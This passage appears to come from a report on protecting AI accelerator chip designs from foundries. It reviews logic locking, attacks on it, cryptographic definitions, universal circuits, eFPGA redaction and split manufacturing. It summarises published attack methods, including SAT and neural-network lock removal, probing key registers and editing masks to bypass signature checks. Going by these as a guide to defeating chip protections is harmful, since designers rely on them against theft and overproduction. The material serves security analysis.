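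Sirone and Subramanyan tried their attacks on 20 benchmark circuits with 209 to 3,839 gates, each locked in four ways with keys of up to 64 bits. Within a time limit of about 17 minutes, the attacks defeated 65 of the 80 locked circuits. For 58 of them, the attacks found a single candidate key from the netlist alone, so the attacker didn't need an oracle. They defeated every circuit when h was an eighth or a quarter of the key length, but only seven of 20 when it was a third, because the solver ran out of time. The attacks also failed on two TTLock circuits in which the design software had merged the detector into the surrounding logic. Such merging happened only with 10-bit keys, which are short enough for the ordinary SAT attack to find.

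If several candidate keys remain, an attacker with an oracle can use key confirmation, which runs the SAT attack on a short list of keys instead of all possible ones. TTLock normally withstands the SAT attack because each query rules out only one key, but confirming the guess 1001 in the example takes a single query. Key confirmation works on any lock for combinational logic, no matter how the attacker arrived at the guess.

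One variant, SFLL-fault, chooses its protected patterns differently, and Sirone and Subramanyan left open the problem of extracting them. Han, Yasin and Rajendran later used the way chip design software processes a circuit to attack locks that first corrupt a function and then correct it (*Does logic locking work with EDA tools?*, 2021).

### Learning to recognise a lock

FALL relies on mathematical properties of one family of locks, and a designer can choose settings that make its tests fail. Alrahis and colleagues instead trained a graph neural network, a model that learns from the connections in a network, to recognise a lock's gates. The model's input for each gate includes its number of connections, the types of gates within two steps of it, and whether it touches a key input or one of the circuit's own inputs or outputs.

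The attacker needs to know which locking scheme the designer used, but not the key. They lock many other circuits with the same scheme, label the added gates and train a model on these examples. The model then labels every gate in the target as part of the original design, the restore unit or the circuit that introduces the errors. The attacker corrects its occasional mistakes using rules about how the gates connect. Removing the restore unit and the error circuit recovers the original function, which stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL) is meant to prevent.

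The researchers tested GNNUnlock on 564 circuits locked with Anti-SAT, TTLock or SFLL-HD. They recovered the original circuit every time and confirmed this with commercial equivalence-checking software. In 192 of these circuits, SFLL-HD's Hamming-distance parameter h was half the key length, the setting that best resists removal, and neither FALL nor a rival attack found any keys. The largest circuits had about 12,000 gates. Training on sets of such circuits mostly took six to nine hours on one graphics card.

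These circuits are far smaller than an accelerator with hundreds of billions of transistors. But the model classifies each gate by its immediate surroundings, so a larger chip should add more gates to label without making each one harder to label. Hiding the lock in a huge design is therefore weak protection.

Simpler XOR locks also contain clues to their keys. The SCOPE attack runs the design software twice, once with a key bit set to 0 and once with it set to 1. The software simplifies the circuit differently each time, and differences in area or power suggest the right value. Another attack, OMLA, trains a graph neural network to predict each key bit from the gates around it. Neither attack needs a working chip. Inserting inverters after key gates, the precaution described earlier, hides the most obvious clue but not all the changes the software makes nearby.

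### SCONE and the paper that examined it

*SCONE* (Han, Xing and colleagues, June 2025) presents a lock in the SFLL family meant to resist both kinds of attack. Earlier work had tried to achieve this by choosing protected patterns that satisfied a condition on their Hamming distance, but the method scaled poorly. SCONE finds the patterns with an SMT solver, a relative of the SAT solver that handles richer constraints, and adds inputs calculated from the original ones. The researchers reported a 350-fold improvement in scalability on the 16,000-gate IBEX processor. They also reported that SCONE resisted five attacks.

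Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*, examined the added inputs thirteen months later. SCONE's designers had argued that adding m inputs to a circuit with n inputs would increase an attacker's brute-force search from 2^n to 2^(n+m) possibilities. But each added input is just the XOR of some of the original ones. Suppose there are three original inputs and two added ones:

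e1 = x1 XOR x2
e2 = x2 XOR x3

Only eight of the 32 possible five-bit strings can occur, one for each choice of x1, x2 and x3. In general, the number of valid inputs remains 2^n.

In one of SCONE's two versions, the circuit that calculates the added inputs is on the chip, and an attacker with the netlist can work out its formulas from a few tests. In the example, setting only x1 to 1 makes e1 = 1 and e2 = 0, so x1 appears only in the formula for e1. Two more tests show which formulas contain x2 and x3. Saha and colleagues recovered the formulas exactly in every circuit they tried, including one with 6,666 inputs and 400 added ones, which took about six hours. On an Arm Cortex-M0 processor, they recovered 400 added inputs in under four minutes.

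In the other version, the calculation happens outside the locked circuit. Saha and colleagues used sampling to confirm that there were no extra possibilities, but they didn't recover the formulas. They couldn't complete the test in six of 16 settings because a million random samples contained too few valid inputs, but the proof covers those settings too.

The brute-force argument failed, but much of SCONE's original case is unchallenged. Recovering the formulas is not the same as recovering the locking key, and Saha and colleagues did not report finding a key. They also did not dispute the 350-fold improvement or show that any of the five attacks worked.

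The researchers' proposed repair adds one AND of two inputs to each formula. None of the attacks they tested worked on the repaired circuits, but their own attack assumes that the formulas contain only XORs. An attacker could adapt it by testing the all-zero input, every input with a single 1 and every input with two 1s, which together reveal any formula of the new kind. For the Cortex-M0's 1,020 inputs, that takes about 521,000 tests, which a computer can simulate easily. The researchers call the repair a first step and not a proof.

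### Turning papers into attackable circuits

Researchers used to have to rebuild a new lock before they could check it, because few papers on logic locking came with public code. In most of the five years to 2025, fewer than a tenth did, according to *LockForge* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Their system uses language-model agents to rebuild locks. One model reads the paper, lists the ideas the code must include, writes the program and tests it on benchmark circuits. Two other models then check the code against the list and answer true-or-false questions about it without seeing the paper.

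The researchers tried this on ten locking schemes. ChatGPT-5 produced working code for all ten, DeepSeek-V3 for two and Gemini 2.5 Pro for none. Without the list of required ideas, even ChatGPT-5's scores fell to between 2 and 6 out of 10, below the pass mark of 8. These models are more than a year old, so the results probably understate what such a system can do today.

LockForge doesn't attack the locks it builds; its creators left that for later work. But it can supply the locked circuits that several attacks need. GNNUnlock, for example, learns from circuits that the attacker has locked, and a program that reproduces the scheme can generate as many as necessary. The SCONE paper cites LockForge in describing how its test circuits were made, and also cites Hector, a 2026 framework that uses language-model agents for logic locking. Designers can no longer expect the lack of public code to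 delay attackers much.

### Putting a cipher in the lock

Several groups have based locks on established ciphers, hoping the locks would be as secure as the ciphers. One older scheme feeds a fixed message and the secret key into a circuit for the AES cipher and uses the 128 output bits to control XOR gates in the main design. Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek (2026), in *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography*, removed the cipher, treated its 128 outputs as an ordinary locking key and ran the SAT attack. This defeated the lock in three to twelve hours, depending on the circuit, without breaking AES.

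The attack recovered the design but not the AES key. A foundry willing to pay for new masks could therefore make chips without the lock, but the attack would not unlock surplus chips made with the original masks.

Their own scheme replaces AES with a smaller cipher and connects it to TTLock, hiding the connections with look-up tables whose contents form part of the key. With the smallest cipher, SIMON, the scheme increased the area of four test circuits by amounts ranging from 1.6% for the largest to 106% for the smallest. The AES scheme had made the smallest circuit 24 times larger. Estimated power rose between two and eleven times, and the longest signal delay rose by 51% to 73%. The power and delay figures may overstate the increases in use, because the cipher's inputs stay fixed after the key has loaded.

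None of the attacks tried in the paper succeeded within three days. The paper concedes that an attacker might locate the TTLock part and guess the protected pattern from its traces, but argues that this would not reveal the cipher's key. That may be enough to prevent overproduction, but a thief who wants the design doesn't need the key, because knowing the protected pattern would be enough to repair the altered circuit. Even unrepaired, the altered circuit in the smallest version is wrong on only one pattern in 4.3 billion, because that version protects a single 32-bit pattern.

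Aksoy and colleagues also note that the security of block ciphers rests on experience with attacks rather than on a reduction to a known hard problem. A cipher can also leak its key through its power consumption, and an attack that measured this broke LoPher, an earlier lock that hid parts of a design inside the PRESENT cipher.

*Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (Ye and Ikeda, 2026) describes a lock that uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. The lock was applied to the part of a RISC-V processor that switches between user programs and the operating system. The designer inverts some of the signals in that part. The chip encrypts the resulting signals, combines them with an encrypted key that cancels the inversions, and decrypts the outcome. Users never see the unencrypted key.

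With the lock added, the design needed 6.0% more look-up tables and 6.9% more registers on a reprogrammable test chip. Ordinary calculations ran at nearly full speed, but the score for system calls fell by 33%. The operating system needed changes, and the chip has to contact a key provider whenever it powers up.

To save space, Ye and Ikeda used small parameters that give an estimated 41 bits of security, or roughly two trillion steps for an attacker. They argue that the real figure is higher, because the estimate assumes many samples from one key while their chip generates a new key at each start. A version with 83 bits would need almost four times as many look-up tables. They did not test resistance to removal, and neither figure measures it. An attacker who cut out the encryption module would be left with at most 54 wires with unknown inversions, which the SAT attack should be able to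 solve with a suitable oracle. The scheme also relies on tamper-proof memory for part of its decryption key.

### Reading the key from a working chip

A locked chip such as the MiG-V has to keep its key in registers for as long as it runs, because its key gates need a constant supply of the key bits. A device that encrypts messages can instead fetch a key from protected memory, use it briefly and erase the copy.

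Researchers have published several ways to recover a lock's stored key. *The Key is Left under the Mat* (Rahman, Tajik and colleagues, 2020) describes using optical probing. Silicon lets infrared light through, so a laser can reach the transistors from the back of a chip, and the reflected light changes slightly with their voltage. *ATPG-Guided Fault Injection Attacks on Logic Locking* (Jain, Rahman and Guin, 2020) describes forcing a key wire to a known value and comparing the chip's output with and without this fault. With a well-chosen input, a change in the output shows that the key bit had the opposite value. The attack needs at most one input pattern per key bit.

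A foundry can also modify a chip so that it leaks its key. In *TAAL*, Jain, Zhou and Guin (2021) designed small hidden circuits that a foundry could add to a layout. The circuits stay inactive during production tests and send the key to the chip's outputs when a rare trigger occurs.

Engels, Hoffmann and Paar (2022) argue that physical attacks like these undermine every logic locking scheme. Researchers usually assume that an attacker can study the netlist and observe a working chip's inputs and outputs, but cannot open the chip or change the masks. That assumption makes little sense when the attacker is a foundry, because foundries routinely probe chips to find out why they failed, and they repair masks as part of normal production.

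A foundry would first have to find the key register, which receives data only from a memory interface and only when the chip starts. Software can search the netlist for registers with this pattern. The foundry then buys an activated chip, probes the candidate registers, and tries the values it reads on a locked chip. The key doesn't change while the chip runs, so the measurement needs no precise timing and can take as long as necessary. One successful measurement lets the foundry unlock the netlist and, if all chips accept the same key, activate surplus chips.

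A designer can limit the use of a stolen locking key by giving each chip individual keys, as in EPIC. Each chip generates a pair of cryptographic keys from its own random numbers. The designer encrypts the shared locking key for that chip and adds a digital signature. Someone who has read the shared key still can't activate other chips, because they can't forge the signature.

Engels and colleagues answer that a foundry can change the masks. The signature check ends in a single wire that signals acceptance or rejection, and connecting that wire to a fixed voltage makes the chip accept anything. The foundry can then use the shared key it probed earlier. Or it can fix the random numbers so that all new chips are identical. If the designer activates chips remotely, the foundry can request a code for one chip and use it on the rest. The same approach defeats CLIP, a scheme in which small manufacturing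 differences give each chip a different locking key.

These changes affect only a few wires, and power lines run close to the gates, so editing existing masks would cost much less than making new ones. The foundry would have to finish the genuine order first, or the designer might receive altered chips. A designer can add shields against probing or sensors that detect polishing of the chip's back, but Engels and colleagues think these measures make an attack harder without fully preventing it.

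Engels and colleagues' argument is convincing about the shared key, but less certain about altering masks for the newest chips. They analysed the attacks on paper but did not carry them out. Their evidence on mask repair includes a 32-nanometre example and a manufacturer's 2012 statement about features below 20 nanometres, while NVIDIA's current accelerators use processes as advanced as 3 nanometres. They also acknowledge that a major foundry may not want to risk its reputation, but point out that many smaller foundries have less to lose. Reputation is a stronger safeguard for frontier AI chips than for most others because TSMC makes most of them, but it depends on TSMC remaining free to protect its reputation.

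They accept that locking still stops many weaker attackers, probably including a single rogue employee at the foundry. It can also help if someone intercepts the layout of a chip that never reaches the open market, because that person has no activated chip to probe and must attack the lock from the netlist alone, as GNNUnlock does.

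## What cryptography can prove about hiding a circuit

The designers of most locks tested them against known attacks, and other researchers then found new ones. Cryptographers try to avoid this by first defining what an attacker can do and what counts as success. They then prove that every attacker within those limits fails or would have to solve a problem that experts consider hard. Chhotaray and Shrimpton think the lack of such definitions and proofs is the root cause of locking's repeated failures, and several groups have tried to provide them.

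### Defining a secure lock

Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking*, treat a lock as a randomised procedure that turns a circuit C into a locked circuit L and a key K, such that

L(K, X) = C(X) for every input X

This requires only that the right key works. Defining what someone without the key must not learn is harder, and some earlier definitions were either impossible or trivial to satisfy.

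The definition introduced with stripped-functionality locking required that, for any circuit, no attacker could produce an equivalent circuit with more than a tiny probability. No lock can meet this definition, because an attacker could ignore the locked netlist and always submit the same 16-bit multiplier. If the secret circuit is a 16-bit multiplier, this attacker succeeds every time.

Di Crescenzo and colleagues' definition compared an attacker who has the locked netlist with someone who has only a working chip, and required that the netlist give the attacker no advantage. But as worded, it allowed the person with the chip to know the secret circuit from the start, so a designer could have met it by publishing the circuit with no lock at all.

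Chhotaray and Shrimpton avoided both mistakes by choosing the secret circuit at random after fixing the attacker's method. But under their definition, the attacker wins only by recovering the whole function, so a lock can meet the definition while exposing half of some circuits.

Beerel and colleagues propose a stricter test in the form of a game. The attacker knows two circuits of the same size. A referee flips a coin, locks one of the two, and hands over the locked netlist without the key. The attacker then guesses which circuit is inside. The lock is secure if

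P(correct guess) ≤ 1/2 + δ

for a small δ and every attacker with a given amount of computing time. A designer may also declare that the lock gives away more than the size, such as the pattern of the wiring, and the two circuits must then have that in common too.

The XOR locks described earlier fail this test. Suppose the two circuits are a AND b and a OR b, and the lock adds a key gate at the output. The key gate can invert the output, but that doesn't turn an AND into an OR. The attacker can see which gate the netlist contains and so guesses correctly every time. Point-function locks fail the same way, because they leave most of the original circuit unchanged.

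The attacker in this game has no working chip, because anyone who knows both circuits could use one to tell them apart by trying an input on which they differ. Beerel and colleagues prove that a lock that passes the test also protects against attackers who have a chip, in that they learn nothing from the locked netlist that they couldn't learn from the chip alone. To see why, suppose someone secretly replaces the attacker's netlist with a locked version of an unrelated circuit of the same size, while the real chip still answers queries. If the attacker then did worse, the attack could be used to tell the two locked circuits apart, which the test rules out.

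The chip alone may already reveal a lot, though. A block of combinational logic with 20 input bits has about a million possible inputs, so an attacker with access to the scan chain can record the output for each one, and no lock can prevent this.

The definition also assumes that the foundry makes the chip as ordered and that nobody probes it, which are the assumptions Engels and colleagues rejected. Beerel and colleagues reply that standard definitions of encryption also leave out physical attacks, and that designers can deal with those separately. Masserova, Garg and colleagues, in *Logic Locking*, independently arrived at a similar definition. They assume an "honest-but-curious" foundry because a dishonest one could always add a hidden circuit that leaks the key. The proofs therefore apply better to a thief who has copied a layout than to a foundry willing to tamper with its customer's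 chips.

### Why no general obfuscator exists

Obfuscating a circuit means scrambling its netlist so that it still works but nobody can understand it, without relying on a key. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no general method can do this in the strongest sense, which would turn a program into a "virtual black box". Anything someone could efficiently compute from the scrambled code of such a program, they could also compute by running the program on inputs of their choice.

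The core of the proof uses two small programs and two long random passwords, a and b. The first program, Secret, returns b if its input is a and returns 0 otherwise. The second, Tester, takes a program as input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b.

Someone who has scrambled code for both programs can feed Secret's code to Tester and get a 1. No scrambling prevents this, because the scrambled Secret must still turn a into b. To get that 1, someone who can only query the programs would have to write their own program that turns a into b without knowing either password. The scrambled code therefore always reveals whether an always-zero program has taken Secret's place, which someone limited to queries almost certainly couldn't detect.

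Barak and colleagues combine the two programs into one and extend the argument to circuits. In their full construction, anyone with working code can reconstruct the entire original program. They also build encryption schemes whose secret key anyone can extract from any program that encrypts with it.

The researchers acknowledge that these examples are contrived. The theorem shows that no method can hide every circuit, but a particular scheduler or memory controller might still be possible to hide. It also doesn't rule out logic locking. Masserova and colleagues point out that a secret key makes the problem easier, because an obfuscated program has to run for anyone who has a copy, while a locked circuit only has to run for those with the key. This advantage is lost if a foundry reads the key from a working chip, because the foundry then has a complete circuit that runs.

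Barak and colleagues suggested weaker goals that their proof does not rule out. The best known is indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function. If a designer could use either of two multipliers of equal size, one from a textbook and one with a clever new arrangement of adders, this obfuscation would hide which one the designer used, but not that the circuit multiplies.

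Scrambling the circuit would also do nothing against overproduction, because the scrambled circuit works without a key. The overhead is also prohibitive. Known constructions replace single bits with large encrypted values, so each gate becomes a long calculation. One early candidate contains a universal circuit as just one of its ingredients, according to Liu, Yu and colleagues in *Pushing the Limits of Valiant's Universal Circuits*. A universal circuit alone has a very large overhead by the standards of chip design.

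### Universal circuits

A universal circuit U can act as any circuit up to a certain size. Besides the ordinary input X, it takes a string of programming bits p that describes the circuit C it should imitate:

U(p, X) = C(X)

To use U as a lock, the designer sends it to the foundry and keeps p as the key. The foundry receives the same netlist whether the secret design is a scheduler or a multiplier. The attacker in the guessing game can therefore do no better than flip a coin, even with unlimited computing time. The foundry learns only the maximum size and the numbers of inputs and outputs.

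Leslie Valiant showed in 1976 how to build such circuits efficiently. His design replaces ordinary gates with universal gates, each with a four-entry table that holds its output for every combination of two input bits. Filling the table with 0001 makes an AND gate, 0111 an OR gate and 0110 an XOR gate. Switches between these gates pass two signals either straight through or crossed over, depending on a programming bit.

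The difficult part is arranging the switches so that any gate's output can reach any later gate without two signals needing the same wire. Valiant's network for n gates contains two networks of about half the size, joined by a number of switches proportional to n. Each half-size network is built the same way, and this continues for about log2 n levels, so the total size is proportional to n log n.

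No design can do fundamentally better. There are at least n^n different circuits of size n, so picking out one of them takes at least n log2 n programming bits. Beerel and colleagues also prove that a lock with a shorter key can pass their test only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. They knew of no existing scheme that relied on such functions, which suggests that existing locks with short keys fail the test.

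The best constant for circuits made of two-input gates comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues. Their headline figure of 3n log2 n counts only AND gates, which dominate the cost in cryptographic protocols. A chip needs the XOR gates too, and the total is about 12n log2 n. For a block of one million gates, log2 n is about 20, so the universal version needs

12 × 1,000,000 × 20 = 240 million gates

That is 240 times the original. At four transistors per gate, the block would need 960 million transistors, or about 0.3% of the 336 billion in NVIDIA's Rubin. The chip might have room for one such block. But if the block were part of Rubin's basic core, 224 copies would use 64% of the chip's transistors. The block would also be much slower, because a signal may have to pass through several switches at each of the 20 levels to get from one gate to the next.

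Disser, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Size Barrier*, reduced the size by a factor of 1.12 to 2.18 for common functions by using larger look-up tables instead of two-input gates. In the best case, hiding the million-gate block would then take about 110 million gates. If the designer reveals how many inputs and outputs each table has, that can reduce the size by up to another factor of 1.45.

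The key for this block is at least 20 million bits long. Masserova and colleagues suggest storing the programming bits on the chip in encrypted form, so the designer only has to load a 128-bit AES key. The guarantee then depends on AES, and a thief needs to steal only that key.

The argument about random queries from the discussion of the SAT attack also applies to a universal circuit. Each gate in the secret circuit has one of 16 functions and two inputs, each from one of up to a million places, so describing a gate takes about 4 + 20 + 20 = 44 bits, and describing a million gates takes about 44 million. By the earlier formula, about three billion random queries would almost certainly rule out every circuit of that size that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs. Finding a circuit that fits the answers may still be impractical, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. It guarantees only that the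 foundry's netlist won't help.

### Embedded reconfigurable logic

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a commercial chip that does roughly what a universal circuit does. It is a grid of look-up tables joined by programmable wiring. An embedded FPGA (eFPGA) is a small grid of this kind inside another chip. In eFPGA redaction, the designer replaces a sensitive module in the layout with an eFPGA and, after manufacture, loads the module's configuration, which serves as the key.

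Masserova and colleagues cite estimates that a circuit on an FPGA is three to four times slower than the same circuit in fixed logic and needs about 14 times the area and power. This is far less than a 240-fold increase because the grid has only enough wiring for typical circuits. As a result, the security proof for universal circuits doesn't apply. The size of an ordinary eFPGA grows in proportion to its number of logic blocks, s, while a universal circuit for s gates must grow as s log s. Some circuits therefore won't fit, and an attacker can rule them out.

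Masserova and colleagues restored the guarantee by giving every gate and input its own row and column in the grid. A circuit with a million gates would then need a trillion logic blocks, which is more than the number of transistors in Rubin. Wider wiring channels reduce this number, but with 100 tracks per channel the circuit would still need 20 billion blocks. A circuit with a thousand gates and inputs would need 20,000 blocks with the same channels, which might be practical for a small but valuable module.

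Other researchers save area by fitting the grid to the module it replaces. *ARIANNA* (2025) describes a design tool that chooses which modules to redact, groups them and adjusts the grid to reduce its overhead. *NuRedact* (2026) goes further by using irregular grids and reports up to nine times less area than ordinary eFPGA redaction. But the universal-circuit proof works because the foundry sees the same netlist whatever the secret is. A grid tailored to one module reveals something about that module, and it is hard to say how much.

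*REDACTOR* (2025) reports the overhead of redacting several modules of a neural-network accelerator. With the better of two types of look-up table, redaction increased the area of three modules by 30%, 107% and 145%, their power by 15%, 49% and 105%, and their delay by 24.5%, 1.6% and 23%, respectively. These increases are much smaller than a factor of 14, perhaps because the comparison includes logic that stayed fixed. The overhead was huge for one very small control circuit, because even a tiny eFPGA needs its own wiring and configuration memory.

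Repeated arithmetic and memory circuits take up most of an AI accelerator's area, and they are poor choices for redaction because every copy would add the overhead again. As with locking, the better candidates are control circuits, such as schedulers, memory controllers and the logic that routes data between cores. Ideally, the redacted circuits would exist in few copies and tolerate a slower clock.

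If redacted logic takes 14 times its original area, redacting 0.1% of a chip makes the chip 1.3% larger, and redacting 1% makes it 13% larger. Rubin's dies have almost no room to grow, so the extra space would have to come from the computing cores.

Redacting a scheduler could prevent overproduction more effectively than a point-function lock, because a chip with a blank scheduler does nothing useful. Redaction does less to stop a competitor from reproducing the chip. The surrounding netlist shows which signals enter and leave the scheduler, so a capable engineering team could design a compatible one without matching the original.

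An attacker with a working chip can also treat the configuration as a very long locking key and run the SAT attack. Programmable wiring makes this harder because many wrong configurations connect gates in loops, which disrupt the basic attack. But Beerel and colleagues list CycSAT, an attack that broke an earlier loop-based lock, and researchers have since used related methods to recover the configurations of redacted test circuits. The physical attacks on stored keys apply to the configuration too.

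### Encrypting the gates

Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, instead encrypt the circuit itself. They rewrite it using only NAND and NOR gates, which are AND and OR gates with inverted outputs. They write 0 for each NAND and 1 for each NOR (or the other way round), put these bits in random order and encrypt them with AES. They then turn the encrypted bits back into gates, leaving the wiring unchanged. The resulting circuit, E, computes a function unrelated to that of the original, C.

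The chip still has to compute C, so a second circuit calculates the correction C XOR E. Combining the two gives the right output:

E XOR (C XOR E) = C

The lock consists of multiplexers, switches that select one of two signals. For each output of the chip, one multiplexer selects either E or its inverse, and another selects either the correction or its inverse. Each multiplexer has a key bit. The designers throw the AES key away because the finished chip never decrypts anything.

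Tests of the scheme covered 13 benchmark circuits with 182 to 10,696 gates, using 44 to 2,890 key bits. Attackers had the netlist but no working chip. OMLA, the graph neural network that predicts key bits, did no better than chance on the larger circuits. Another attack, which predicts how the multiplexers should connect, reached about 70% accuracy in some cases. Three rival schemes added 1.8 to 2.4 times as much area as this one and 1.9 to 2.8 times as much power, though one of them, which uses look-up tables, slowed the circuits less.

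But these equations imply that the lock is very weak against anyone with a working chip. A wrong key bit can only invert E or the correction. Inverting one of them inverts the final output, and inverting both changes nothing. So with any key, each output of the circuit is either always right or always inverted. An attacker can load any key, try one input and compare the result with the working chip's. Adding an inverter to every output that differs makes the circuit correct for all inputs. This takes a single query, however many key bits there are. Karn and colleagues leave attacks with a working chip to future work.

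The scheme also fails the guessing game, which involves no working chip. An attacker who knows the two candidate circuits can win by checking which one matches the locked circuit apart from inverted outputs. AES doesn't help, because the correction circuit restores the function that the encryption removed. Masserova and colleagues had used inverted outputs as an example of a "lock" that corrupts every result but still reveals the whole design.

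The scrambling does make the netlist harder to read. Karn and colleagues tested it with a neural network that identifies what parts of a circuit do, such as addition. The network's score fell from 72% on unprotected circuits to 26% on encrypted ones, compared with 29% for the scheme based on look-up tables. The scrambling could therefore slow down a thief who wants to understand a stolen netlist, but not one who only wants to copy it.

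## Dividing fabrication between foundries and between dies

With locking and redaction, one foundry still receives a complete layout and lacks only a key. In split fabrication, the designer withholds part of the layout itself. One foundry makes the transistors and another makes some of the wiring. This suits the order in which foundries build chips, since they finish the transistors first and then add metal one layer at a time. Engineers number the metal layers from the bottom, so M1 is the lowest and M2 is the next. Short vertical connections called vias join each layer to the one above.

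### How a split works

Perez and Pagliarini (2020), in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing*, describe a process with roughly these steps.

1. The designer draws the layout with a hybrid process design kit, which combines the rules of both foundries, and chooses a metal layer at which to cut it.
2. An advanced foundry that the designer doesn't trust receives the layers up to the cut. It makes the transistors and the lowest wires.
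3. The unfinished wafers go to a second foundry that the designer does trust. This foundry aligns its masks with the pattern already on each wafer and adds the remaining wires.
4. Test and packaging firms, which the designer usually also has to trust, finish the chips.

For the three-bit counter from earlier sections, the first foundry would see three registers, an inverter, an AND gate and two XOR gates. If the cut came just above M1, it would see almost none of the wires between them. Knechtel and colleagues call the first foundry's view a "sea of largely unconnected gates". The second foundry sees wires but no gates.

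Splitting fabrication between two foundries also makes overproduction harder. The first foundry can run extra wafers but can't finish them, and the second can finish only the wafers it receives.

### The IARPA programme and its chips

Engineers first proposed split manufacturing to improve yield (the share of chips that work) rather than security, according to *RTL Interconnect Obfuscation By Polymorphic Switch Boxes For Secure Hardware Generation* (2024). Richard Jarvis and Michael McIntyre obtained a patent on a "split manufacturing method" in March 2007, which Patent Leaderboard's *Richard W. Jarvis* lists under the chip company AMD. The application was public by May 2004, according to the references in *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019).

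Dividing fabrication for security began with a white paper that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities sent to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in about 2006. IARPA, its counterpart for US intelligence, took up the idea in 2011 with its Trusted Integrated Chips programme. The intelligence agencies wanted the performance of foreign foundries without showing them sensitive designs. Polla (2011), in *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, told prospective contractors to expect 15 to 25 masks at the foreign foundry and one to eight at a secure American one. IARPA (2011) planned to start at 130 nanometres and reach 22 nanometres after five years. The contractors included Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon Vision Systems, according to IARPA's *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*.

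Polla also considered a way to hide a design more thoroughly. The foreign foundry could make a uniform array of transistors, which would reveal nothing about the circuit, and the American foundry could turn it into a particular chip through the wiring alone. He warned that this would significantly reduce the quality of the design. Ordinary gates perform better, but someone who sees them can tell which types the design uses and where they are.

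Vaidyanathan, Das and colleagues (2014), in *Building trusted ICs using split fabrication*, split 130-nanometre test chips after M1 and reported negligible penalties in speed and area. The same group made other chips with GlobalFoundries in Singapore as the untrusted foundry and IBM in Burlington, Vermont, as the trusted one. One was a one-kilobit memory that ran as fast as a conventionally made version while using 75% of the area and 88% of the power. These savings came from a more efficient method of generating the memory, which the researchers used only for the split version, rather than from splitting itself.

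Another group split the fabrication of a reprogrammable chip at 65 nanometres. According to Perez and Pagliarini's summary, three of these demonstrations had almost no faults and a performance overhead of about 5%. However, these were small test chips, and the memory measurements came from only ten of them, so the results are weak evidence about the yield of a large chip in mass production.

Walraven, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Failure Analysis and Process Verification of High Density Copper ICs*, describe a larger chip, with eight metal layers, from Sandia National Laboratories and the manufacturer Novati. One foundry made the transistors and metal layers M1 to M4, and the other made M5 to M8. Every die on every wafer failed its first electrical test.

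One of the two problems was that some vias between the upper layers didn't connect, because etching had broken through a thin protective layer and the copper underneath had oxidised. The second foundry made all of these layers, so the same fault could have occurred in an ordinary chip. A thicker protective layer fixed it.

The other problem came from the handover. The first foundry had covered M4 with a film 35 nanometres thick before shipping the wafers. The second foundry placed the wafers face down to roughen their backs, which damaged the film and exposed the wires. Cleaning chemicals then dissolved the copper inside some wires, and the hollow wires collapsed. Elsewhere, lumps of copper 10 to 20 micrometres across caused short circuits between wires. The first foundry switched to a three-layer film 470 nanometres thick, and the second changed its wafer holder. These changes reduced the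 defects, but the engineers were still working on the short circuits when they published.

### Making two foundries' layers fit

When a designer splits a modern chip's fabrication between two foundries, the first foundry has to stop at a metal layer. Foundries etch the hole for each via together with the trench for the wire above it and fill both with copper in one step, so the same foundry must make both. The second foundry's lowest vias then land on the first foundry's highest wires.

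Each via needs a margin of metal around it, called the enclosure, so that a small misalignment doesn't leave it hanging over the edge of the wire. If W is the untrusted foundry's minimum wire width at the cut, V the trusted foundry's minimum via width and E its minimum enclosure, the basic rule is

W ≥ V + 2E

Suppose the trusted foundry makes vias 70 nanometres wide and requires 15 nanometres of metal on each side. The wire below must then be at least

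70 + 2 × 15 = 100 nanometres wide

In a 45-nanometre process that researchers often use as a model, the wires repeat every 140 nanometres on the third metal layer (M3) and every 280 on the fourth (M4). If half of each interval is metal, the wires are 70 and 140 nanometres wide. Splitting fabrication after M3 would therefore miss the 100-nanometre minimum width by 30 nanometres, while splitting it after M4 would exceed the minimum by 40.

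The designer can make the lower cut workable by widening the wires wherever a via lands, but this takes up area. Newer processes also have separate rules for wire ends, T-shaped junctions and vias with metal on only some sides, so Perez and Pagliarini say the simple inequality is no longer sufficient. One permitted via shape is enough to make two processes compatible in principle, but a practical layout needs several to choose from.

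### Splitting a frontier AI chip

In the processes used for frontier AI chips, the lowest wires are less than 20 nanometres wide and about as far apart. The 100-nanometre landing spot from the example would touch the neighbouring wires on both sides. Splitting fabrication after M1 would therefore require a second foundry that can make vias nearly as fine as the first one's. Polla pointed out in 2011 that the first wiring layers require the same level of equipment as the transistors. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel work at roughly this level, and a designer that trusted one of them with the finest wiring might as well order the whole chip there.

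A higher cut is easier to manufacture but hides fewer connections. Perez and Pagliarini tabulate two encryption circuits in which a cut after M3 would hide only 7% of the connections in the smaller circuit and 3% in the larger, because the rest don't use M4 or any higher layer. The hidden share would probably be larger in an accelerator, which has more long wires than these small circuits, but most connections in any chip run between neighbouring gates.

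Ready-made memory blocks push the cut higher still, because they use four or five metal layers internally, while ordinary gates typically use two. A cut below M5 may therefore go through the memory, which someone would then have to redesign for two foundries. This is a serious problem for accelerators because their compute dies contain large amounts of memory. Some suppliers also give the designer only an outline of a block and have the foundry insert the finished layout later, so the designer doesn't have the layout it would need to split the block.

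So the realistic option is to split fabrication above metal layer M5. The advanced foundry would see every gate, complete memory blocks and most of the short wires. It would mainly lack the long connections between parts of the chip. Those are valuable, but the foundry may be able to infer many of them from the positions of the gates, as the next section explains.

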